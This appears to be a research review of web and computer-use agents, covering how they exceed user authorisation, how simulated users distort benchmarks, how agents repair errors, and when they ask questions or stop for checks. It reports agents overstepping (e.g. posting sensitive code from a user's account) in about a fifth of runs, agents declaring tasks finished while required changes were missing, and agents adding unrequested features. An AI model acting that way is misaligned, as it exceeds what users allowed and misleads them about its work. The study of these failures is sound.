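The researchers, mostly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond the instruction. In one, the agent may diagnose a programming error and consult a forum but may not post there from the user's account. The agent exceeds its authority by posting a reply containing sensitive code, then completes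 the task by reporting the correct fix.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so finishing the job was no sign that the agent had stayed within bounds. More reasoning made little difference, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

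In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when they encountered planted malicious instructions. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to recognise attacks, whereas an ordinary workflow that makes the next step convenient gives no cause for suspicion.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and put something in each to tempt the agent, so the true rate for everyday requests could be much lower. But they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the results can't show whether the rate rises as a run gets longer.

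Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so part of the difference may reflect the kinds of tasks that prompted questions. The simulated user also refused every out-of-bounds action the agent proposed, while a busy person might approve some without checking.

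### How far to trust simulated users

The PersonaCUABench results depend heavily on a language model's simulation of how people write, answer and judge. Two studies have compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave more of the information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This made the agent's job easier and inflated its success rate.

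An index from 0 to 100 combines the differences. For each kind of behaviour, it compares the simulated rate M with the human rate H using 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H). If people expressed uncertainty in 40% of messages and a simulator did so in 20%, the simulator would score 67 out of 100 on that measure. The index also covers task results and satisfaction ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

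Simulated users differed most from people in style, such as politeness and length, where the best simulator scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. The gap in how users gave information was smaller, at 88.9 against 97.9, which is somewhat reassuring for research on incomplete requests, where the information matters more than the tone. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, so a newer model such as GPT-5.6-terra isn't necessarily more realistic.

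Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers would often treat a nine-point difference between two agents as real progress.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the shop tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always completed. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, fairly close to the 45.2% with US participants. But the match was much worse at particular levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed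 with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time.

Some of the first gap is expected. A task that fails all five attempts has failed partly by chance, and would probably do better on another five even with the same simulator. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by chance, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could account for much of it.

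The averages also hid a difference between speakers of different dialects. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would not reveal this difference, so an agent that scores well on it may still misread some people much more often than others.

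PersonaCUABench varies the user, but a separate check found that what its personas wrote clearly expressed only 15.4% of the profile traits examined. The simulated users' satisfaction ratings are uncertain too. Two people rated a sample of the results, and each matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37% of the time, although they were usually within one point.

The errors could push the results in either direction. Real people might leave out more than the simulated users did, which would make the 17.1% for unexpressed requirements too low. They might also invent fewer conditions when asked a question, which would make questions more useful than they were in the simulation. The overall fall in completion is large and appears in all nine models, so wording very probably matters with real users too. The exact size of the fall and the differences between older and younger users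 are much less dependable. Li and colleagues warn against applying the group differences to real populations.

Replacing the simulator with people solves only part of the problem. In both τ-bench studies, participants played a customer whose wishes somebody else had written down. They could be vague or impatient in ways a model wasn't, but they had no reason to see a pair of orange shoes and realise that they wanted black ones.

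## Which errors agents repair by themselves

An agent that clicks the wrong field or starts the wrong task may correct the error itself as it keeps working, before anyone steps in. Researchers call this self-recovery. If agents did this reliably, most interruptions would waste the person's time.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) divide self-recovery into three stages, which they illustrate with a flight search on Delta's website. The agent makes the error at steps 3 and 4, when it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport. It recognises the problem at step 5. It repairs the error at step 8, five steps after the first wrong click, by reopening Delta's site, where it can resume the search.

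A repair in this sense fixes only the local error, and the agent could still go on to pick the wrong flight. The middle stage is also sometimes invisible. An agent that has found one product over budget and another that qualifies may keep switching between the two pages, then choose the right one without ever mentioning that it was in a loop.

### How often and how quickly

To measure self-repair, Duan and colleagues built ReInBench from existing recordings of 1,259 runs, in which they found 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. Agents repaired 725 of the errors, 172 of them without any visible sign of having noticed the error.

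On tasks from OSWorld, which mix desktop programs with browsing, three models repaired 54.8% of their errors. On live websites from Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 repaired 66 of its 201 errors (32.8%). The last column below shows the number of unrepaired errors per run.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Lasting errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
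| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The comparison can't establish that errors on live websites are harder to repair. All the web runs came from one agent, GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct, so the model and the harness differ as well as the tasks. The web recordings also contain no screenshots or full copies of the pages. Annotators had only the agent's text, the feedback on its actions and some details of the elements it selected, so they could easily have missed a repair that was visible only on the page.

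The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. On tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. But the repair rate may not keep rising, because if newer agents stop making the easy mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors will be hard ones.

When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly, after a median of two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on web tasks. These medians leave out the errors that agents never repaired. Suppose agents make 100 errors on OSWorld tasks. They eventually repair about 55, and they make at least half of those repairs within two steps. That leaves about 73 errors, of which agents will repair 28 at most. An error that has survived two steps therefore has at most about a 38% chance of being repaired, down from 55% at the start.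 On web tasks, the same calculation lowers the chance from 33% to about 20% after three steps. The slowest repairs took 78 steps on OSWorld tasks and 48 on web tasks. How long a person can safely wait for a repair depends on what the agent might do in the meantime.

### Repaired errors and finished tasks

In the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none.

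A fifth of the runs without any repair still succeeded, so some of the errors must have been harmless, or at least outside what the final check covered. Of the runs with every marked error repaired, 40% failed, perhaps because the agent ran out of steps or made a mistake that nobody marked. Partial repair may show no benefit because a partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, while a run with no repairs may contain only one. Easy tasks also make both repair and success more likely, so the 60.0% success rate of fully repaired runs doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

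Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their repairs during a run. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors had the same type, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. An agent can certainly reuse a fix that is still in its history. But every pair starts with an error that the agent repaired, so a later error of the same type is probably also repairable. The figures would look much the same if agents learned nothing and some types of error were easier to repair than others.

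### Predicting whether a repair will come

If waiting is right for some errors and wrong for others, it would help to know which is which at the start. ReCoF, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, makes this prediction at the step where the error occurs. (It predicts only what the agent will do, which is a different problem from predicting when a person will want to step in.)

ReCoF receives the request and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. They include the agent's recorded reasoning, its actions, the feedback it got and any screenshots. Several small predictors, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, each give a score pⱼ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the error is more likely to last. Separately, a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, looks at the same stretch of the run and gives a yes-or-no verdict: a = 1 if it expects the error to last and a =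 0 if it expects a repair. Leaving out some scaling and an adjustment for the agent's model, ReCoF combines them like this:

q = σ(b + ca + Σⱼ [wⱼ + (2a − 1)vⱼ] pⱼ)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and b, c, wⱼ and vⱼ are weights that ReCoF learns from recorded outcomes. The term in brackets adjusts each predictor's weight according to the language model's verdict. If w is 1 and v is 0.5, a predictor has a weight of 1.5 when the language model predicts that the error will last and 0.5 when it predicts a repair. ReCoF averages the results of three versions of this formula and flags the error if the average reaches a threshold set separately for each agent's model.

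The test used 238 errors from OSWorld tasks. The published percentages imply that 94 of them were lasting errors, divided as follows:

| Agent's model | Lasting errors | Found by GLM-5.3-Flash alone | Found by ReCoF | ReCoF's warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 56.6% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 56.5% | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 | 44.4% | 58.9% | 71.1% |

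ReCoF missed between 25% and 41% of the lasting errors, about three in ten overall, and about three in ten of its warnings were about errors the agent later repaired. It scored 73% to 74% for all three models on Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to predicting repairs and predicting lasting errors. It beat the best alternative by 11.3 points for Kimi K2.5 but by only 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less than the variation between repeated trainings.

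The problem would be harder in practice because the researchers gave ReCoF the step that contained the error, and a real monitor would have to find that step first. The study also only compared predictions with recordings of what happened, so it doesn't show whether intervening on the flagged errors would have helped agents complete more tasks.

### Slips and misreadings

Slips usually show on the page, so agents probably repair them far more often than misreadings, which often don't show. But Duan and colleagues don't report repair rates by type of error.

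*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, by Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports recovery separately for different types of error, though for desktop tasks and older agents. The researchers took failed runs, fixed any unrelated earlier mistakes, and replayed each run up to the decisive error or a few steps beyond it. Another agent then took over with the history so far. On average, agents completed the task after 45.4% of typing errors, 43.1% of clicks on the wrong element and 35.2% of badly aimed actions. They completed it after only 16.7% of errors in which the first agent had misunderstood the objective, and 12.7% of those in which it had worked on the wrong target, such as the wrong file or column.

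The gap is large and in the expected direction, but it rests on only 23 misunderstood objectives and 21 typing errors among the source runs. The measure is also completion of the whole task, so the misunderstood tasks may have been harder to finish. On the other hand, the agent taking over could read the request afresh, which should have made it easier for that agent to recover from a misreading than for the agent that made it.

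*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the lack of a visible sign of error itself makes a difference. It tests e-commerce workflows that run through software tools instead of web pages, using 167 situations in three versions each. In each version, a tool has returned the correct value, a plausible but wrong value, or an obvious failure. One wrong value labels someone who mostly watches local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned it. Ten recent models succeeded about half as often with wrong values as with correct ones, and every model handled wrong values worse than obvious failures. Because the rest of the situation stayed the same, task difficulty can't explain this difference.

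Browser agents also trust what the page displays. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered working websites for *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. In one group of 504 runs, the site showed a change as successful when the server had saved nothing, and agents failed 70% of these runs. They could have caught the problem by reloading the data. Across all the alterations, in 75% of the six main agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so this weakness was still common in early 2026.

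Many steps can pass before any sign of an error appears. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failed runs and found a median of 17 steps between the decisive error and the first clear evidence of it. In 60% of the cases where evidence appeared, it came only at the final step. This is compatible with the two-step median in ReInBench, because Duan and colleagues timed errors that agents repaired, while Hu and colleagues looked only at runs that failed. In one failed run, an agent counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies, and every later page was consistent with an order for nine.

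But an agent can fail to repair an error even when the screen shows a sign of it. On a different task, the agent that ordered the trophies typed a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent decided the command was still running and waited 96 times, until it ran out of steps.

Web agents probably repair slips more often than misreadings, but this is an inference from these studies, none of which compares the two on ordinary websites. Errors about a user's unstated preferences are even further from what the studies tested, because the agents in *RITE* could at least fetch the correct value again from the tool.

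### Noticing an error and going back

Agents that recognise an error they have made still usually fail to complete the task. Hu and colleagues had six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, resume their own failed runs at or after the decisive error, without a warning. No agent recognised the problem in more than 44.0% of cases. On average, agents completed the task in 15.6% of the attempts where they recognised the problem and 12.2% of those where they didn't. Many agents identified a problem and then left the wrong data in place or fixed only part of it. The gap may also be small because the scoring counted recognition only in an agent's first three stretches of reasoning, so agents that caught the error later were counted as unaware.

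Agents can go back to an earlier state more often than they do on their own. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into faulty states and checked whether they restored an earlier, sound one. Without prompting, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom did. When they told agents to go back and showed them the screen to return to, the success rate rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. This test is stricter than ReInBench's, where an agent could also repair an error by finding another way forward. The instruction told the agent both that something was wrong and where to return, as a shoe buyer would by saying "go back to the list and start from there".

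Adding recovery steps had a small effect on how many tasks the agents finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% on OSWorld over two runs, which is within normal variation. EvoCUA-32B, an open model that was poor at backtracking, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, probably because its failed attempts left it in a worse state than the original error had.

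## Deciding whether to ask the user

A well-timed question can reveal a misreading that the agent would not notice by itself. But each question takes the user's time, so the agent has to decide when one is worth asking.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes a program called LookOut that had to make a similar choice. LookOut read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing.

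LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the person wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Suppose LookOut scores 1 for acting when the person wants an appointment or doing nothing when they don't, and 0 for the wrong choice. If p is the probability that they want one, acting has an expected value of p and doing nothing has an expected value of 1 − p. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because the person gets the right result but has to answer a question. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

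These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone focused on other work, so LookOut should require more certainty before acting in that case. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

A web agent has already received a request, so doing nothing is rarely sensible. It mostly has to choose between acting on its best reading and asking. Let q be the chance that this reading is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. If the agent acts, the person loses L with probability q and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of qL. If the agent asks and the answer settles the matter, the person loses c. The agent should therefore ask when:

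qL > c

Suppose an agent is 95% sure it has understood a request, and answering a question would take the user 20 seconds. Correcting a mistake would take 300 seconds for the wrong toothpaste and 10,800 seconds, or three hours, for the wrong flight. With these invented times, acting without asking would lose the user an average of 15 seconds on the toothpaste and 540 on the flight, so the question is worth asking only for the flight.

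| Purchase | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice | Certainty at which asking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste | 0.05 × 300 = 15 seconds | 20 seconds | Act | 93.3% |
| Flight | 0.05 × 10,800 = 540 seconds | 20 seconds | Ask | 99.8% |

The agent is equally sure in both cases, so a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would get the flight wrong.

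The delay a question causes also varies. Twenty seconds is a reasonable estimate for someone at the keyboard, but if they have gone to lunch, the run may stop for an hour. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before they opened the calendar, and LookOut used these times to delay its offers. A web agent could ask what it can at the start, while the person is still there, but some questions arise only later, as when the shoe buyer's agent reaches the menu of sizes.

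The rule makes two large assumptions: that the agent knows its own chance of being wrong, and that the answer will settle the matter.

### Agents that don't notice the gap

Suppose the agent booking the flight is 99.9% confident but is right only 95% of the time. It will estimate the expected loss at 10.8 seconds and book without asking, although the true expected loss is still 540 seconds.

Agents often behave as if they were this overconfident. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on building websites, a coding task rather than a browsing one. They rewrote 101 complete specifications in the style of four kinds of simulated user: one who gave only the bare request, one who rambled, one who described everything through moods and metaphors, and one who contradicted themselves. At each step, the agent could ask a question, write code, inspect the site or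 submit it.

The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty, and asked roughly one question per hundred tasks. It met 53.7% for users who rambled but only 26.5% for users who said too little. The agents were evidently much better at finding requirements in a long, messy message than at noticing that some were missing.

Models also added things nobody had requested. Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 62.4% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, which asked the most questions (almost one per task). Wang and colleagues interpret the additions as a substitute for asking. That may be right, but GPT-4.1-mini also wrote a third as much code, which left less room for extras, and it met only 29.4% of the requirements. The scoring is also strict with reasonable guesses, because it counts every detail removed from the specification as something the user wanted, whereas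 a real person who doesn't mention a background colour may not care about it.

*EgoUseBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from browsers. It tests agents that use a browser and receive first-person images, and it includes 28 tasks in which the request could refer to more than one item. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs on these tasks. Reviewers then checked what each agent knew when it chose the item. In 69 of the 78 successes, at least two items still fitted the request, and the agent had received a clarifying answer in only three.

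These agents guessed and were right, so a test of only the final result would have found no problem. If the 34 failed runs were all guesses too, the agents guessed correctly about two-thirds of the time. With a one-in-three chance of error, asking a 20-second question saves time on average whenever the wrong item would take more than a minute to fix.

### Questions that don't settle the matter

The other assumption is that the answer removes the error. If it does so only with probability r, the agent should ask when rqL > c. The flight question is still well worth asking, because it would save an average of 54 seconds even if the answer corrected only one misreading in ten. For the toothpaste question, the expected loss is 30 seconds if the agent is 90% sure, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer corrects the error at least two-thirds of the time.

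*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how asking the user questions affects agents' work on Android phones. It has 240 tasks for 25 apps, written at four levels of clarity. The most detailed request lists the buttons to press to order a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The next level gives the same order without the steps. An incomplete request mentions only the Filet-O-Fish meal, and an ambiguous one is for "a hamburger meal".

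AutoGLM, which could not ask questions in this test, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, which could ask, scored 26.2% on incomplete requests. When the researchers retested Fairy on the incomplete requests it had carried out successfully, this time without letting it ask questions, it failed all of them.

The test's design exaggerates the benefit of asking because it makes guessing almost hopeless. Whenever a request leaves out a detail, the simulated user wants something other than the app's default. If the app offers ordinary Coke, for example, the user always wants Coke Zero. Real people often want the default, so an agent that accepts it without asking will sometimes be right.

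Even in this setting, agents learned little from their questions. The best version of Fairy recovered an average of 17.7% of the missing information. Sun and colleagues also counted four kinds of bad question:

- asking for something the user has already said
- asking about something that doesn't matter to the user
- asking the user to choose without showing the options
- asking permission for a trivial step, such as pressing a confirm button

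The browser agents in PersonaCUABench also often asked for information the user had already given, and forcing one of them to ask didn't improve its results.

Agents also have to use the answer well. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 older models on travel planning with mock search tools. The simulated travellers revealed their preferences indirectly. Someone who wanted a direct flight might say they kept a tight schedule and liked to minimise transit time. When models could choose only one option for each part of the trip, no model touched on a real preference in more than 34% of its messages to the traveller. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B brought out similar shares of the preferences, 27% and 29%, but GPT-4o scored 0.329 out of 1 for its choices and Qwen3-8B scored 0.180.

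Sometimes the user doesn't yet know what they want, as with some of the toothpaste buyers in CowCorpus. *AmbiBench* includes such tasks, such as seeing which shops are nearby, but it gives the simulated user a fixed choice in advance. Its results therefore can't show what happens when someone makes up their mind along the way. Showing an undecided buyer three toothpastes with their prices is probably better than asking an open question, because the options help them find out what they want.

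### Training on the value of an answer

Two training methods from October 2026 try to teach models which questions are useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that an informative answer may still be useless. If an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the traveller prefers won't help, but asking when they need to arrive might.

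CLEAT measures a question's value by comparing what happens with and without it. For a conversation h and a missing piece of information z, such as the travel date, the value is:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the agent's expected score if it first asks about z, and V is its expected score if it carries on as usual, which may include asking questions of its own. Training works like this:

1. A fixed procedure lists up to six pieces of information that might be missing.
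2. The agent finishes the task five times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. It carries on as usual in two runs, asks about one item first in two more, and asks about another item in the fifth.
3. The average score after a question, minus the average score without it, gives an estimate of its value. If the usual runs score 0.2 and 0.4 and the runs with the question score 0.6 and 0.8, the question is worth 0.4.
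4. A small network called the controller learns to predict these values from the conversation. Its predictions influence which questions the agent tries in the next round.
5. The agent learns from the same runs. Training makes it more likely to repeat choices that beat the usual runs, including good uses of an answer.

The cycle then repeats because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. The value rises if the agent gets better at using answers and falls if it gets better at working alone. After training, the controller asks about the item with the highest predicted value, as long as that value is above zero. Once no item qualifies, the agent continues by itself.

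Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, five of which appear below. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Test | Untrained model | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Recognising incomplete requests | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
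| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Retail customer service | 20.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The improvement in travel planning is large. The airline and telecom leads are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, and the model still failed at least about two-thirds of the customer-service tasks. After training, the agent kept most of its travel gain without the controller, scoring 59.5%, so the agent itself had learned to ask or to use answers better.

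The airline score fell from 35.0% to 23.3% when training was guided toward questions whose answers revealed the most about the user's goal. One possible reason is that these questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

CLEAT avoids the problem of overconfidence because it doesn't use the agent's own estimate of q. It learns from scores how much a question helps, including the cases where the agent fails to make use of the answer. But it does not fully account for the other side of the inequality. Where a benchmark sets no penalty for a question, CLEAT counts only the turns the question uses up. With a threshold of zero, it would ask about the toothpaste to save an expected 15 seconds, even though answering takes 20.

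The training would also be hard to reproduce on live websites, because it has to return to exactly the same point several times and real shops change their prices and stock. All the users were simulated, and none of the tests involved a browser.

### Training on details that researchers hid

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested the other method with real people, though for generating images, in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hid between one and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and had a model turn the rest into a short, natural request.

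The assistant, Qwen3-8B, saw only the short request. It could ask one question for each hidden detail, and a simulated user with the full description answered only what it asked. The assistant then wrote its own full description, and another model checked which hidden details it contained. The reward was the share recovered:

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details

For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Most attempts would include details that were easy to guess from the request, so those details gave little advantage, and attempts beat the average mainly by asking good questions.

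Training used 290 descriptions, and the final test used 78. After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details from a patient simulated user, up from 27.7%, while asking the same number of questions. When it could not ask questions, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after). The assistant had therefore learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

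The trained assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked fewer than there were hidden details and recovered fewer of those details. This isn't surprising, because training had fixed the number of questions. The method teaches a model much more about what to ask than about whether to ask, which is the decision in Horvitz's rule.

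Training with impatient users, who might stop answering at any point, didn't help either. When tested with impatient users, the assistant trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

The study with people included 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. Every participant used both the original model and the one trained on patient users.

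| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model helped people get closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time. The gain in similarity nearly doubled, although both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1. The questions were about 21 words longer, so just counting them would exaggerate how much effort people saved. People may have saved some of that time by waiting less, because the trained model generated less than half as much text, most of it hidden reasoning.

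This is encouraging evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could check it to answer every question. A shoe buyer who hasn't yet seen the orange pair has no such reference. The trained model's advantage was also clearest when people answered three to five questions. It had no clear advantage after one question, and someone buying toothpaste may not tolerate more than that.

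### Asking less by remembering or by keeping things reversible

Besides asking better questions, an agent can reduce the expected loss by using what it knows about the person, which lowers q, or by acting in a way that is easy to undo, which lowers L.

Horvitz's LookOut learned by watching its user. When a person opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. A web agent could similarly take a shoe size from an old order. Suppose past purchases raise the agent's certainty about a toothpaste brand from 80% to 95%. The expected loss falls from 60 seconds to 15, and the question is no longer worth asking. If old bookings raise its certainty about a flight from 95% to 99%, the expected loss is still 108 seconds, so the agent should ask.

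A user's history works best for facts that stay the same. It is much less reliable when the user is buying shoes as a present, or bought last year's toothpaste only because the shop had nothing else. It also tends to miss what is new about a request, such as needing the shoes by Saturday, which may be why user profiles helped so little in PersonaCUABench.

The agent can make its mistakes less harmful by filling the cart without paying or writing an email without sending it. Horvitz recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If the scheduling program LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the person choose. This approach works particularly well for matters of taste, because the person can react to an actual pair of shoes.

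A harness could enforce such a limit. *ClawBench* (2026) runs agents on live websites and blocks the final irreversible request, so that a test doesn't place a real order. But the benchmark sets up the block separately for each task, while a harness for everyday use would have to detect the irreversible step on a site it had never seen.

Even when a mistake is reversible, someone has to notice it before it can be fixed. Suppose the agent prepares a flight booking but doesn't pay, and a person who notices a wrong flight can fix it in 120 seconds. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is only 6 seconds, so the agent needn't ask. But if the person overlooks half of the wrong flights and pays for them, the expected loss rises to 273 seconds. Asking becomes worthwhile once the person misses more than about one wrong flight in 40.

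The case for asking more is therefore strongest when a mistake would be serious or easy to overlook and the person already knows the answer, such as a travel date or a spending limit. If the person hasn't formed a preference yet, it is usually more useful for the agent to make a choice they can reverse. If the answer is a stable fact recorded in an old order, the agent can often look it up. This division is an inference from the drawbacks of each approach, since none of these studies compares all three on the same browser tasks.

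## Choosing when to stop for a check

When an agent stops for a check, a person looks at what it has done so far. This can help even when the agent is confidently wrong, whereas a question helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing. The main difficulty with checks is deciding when the agent should stop for one.

If the person confirms every step, no error gets further than one step, but they do almost as much work as they would without an agent. If they check only the finished result, an early misreading can spoil everything that follows. Suppose the shoe buyer wanted women's shoes and the agent searches for men's. It may then set the price filter, compare reviews, pick a size and fill the cart without another mistake, but the buyer still has to work out where the run went wrong, and the agent has to repeat nearly all of it. If the buyer had checked after the first search,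 the agent would have had to repeat only that step. A mistake at the very end, such as adding two pairs instead of one, is easy to fix even if nobody checks until then.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise three agents on five tasks, including a hotel booking and a grocery order. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The participants weren't keen on checking every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

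### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The eight participants mostly dealt with errors in the same way:

1. They confirmed whether the result matched what they wanted.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
4. They waited while the agent redid that step and everything after it.

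The model assigns a time to each stage. Let c be the time to confirm at a check, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f the time to explain the correction, and r the time the agent takes to redo one step. The full model lets these times vary from step to step. Let pₖ be the chance that the agent gets step k right.

Suppose the person knows that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The chance that all the steps in between are right is:

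P(i, j) = pᵢ₊₁ × pᵢ₊₂ × … × pⱼ

The chance that the first error is at step m is the chance that the agent gets every step before m right and then gets m wrong:

F(i, m) = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

The expected time from step i to a correct finish is then:

T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) V(j) + Σₘ F(i, m) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time remaining after step j if all later checks are placed optimally, so V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible j.

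Each check takes the person some effort. If every step is right, they carry on from step j. If the first error is at step m, they inspect the steps up to m, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo steps m to j. They are then sure only of the steps before m, so they carry on from m − 1.

The formula also shows why early errors take longer to correct. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues assume that a person needs 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. If the person checks only at the end, correcting an error in the first step takes 163 seconds, 3 to find it and 160 to redo all 16 steps. An error in the last step takes only 58 seconds, because the person inspects every step (48 seconds) but redoes just one. With a check after step 4, the first-step error would take 43 seconds to correct.

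### Working backward through five steps

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so the chance that all five are right is about 32%. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. The example leaves out f because every error needs a correction no matter when the person finds it, so f doesn't affect where the checks should go.

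The calculation starts at the end, where there is always a check. If the first four steps are right, only step 5 remains:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

V(4) appears on both sides because the agent may get step 5 wrong again. Solving the equation gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

After step 3 there are two options. Checking after step 4 would bring the expected time to 3.06, while waiting until step 5 would bring it to 2.39, so waiting is better. Repeating this back to the start gives the whole schedule:

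| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
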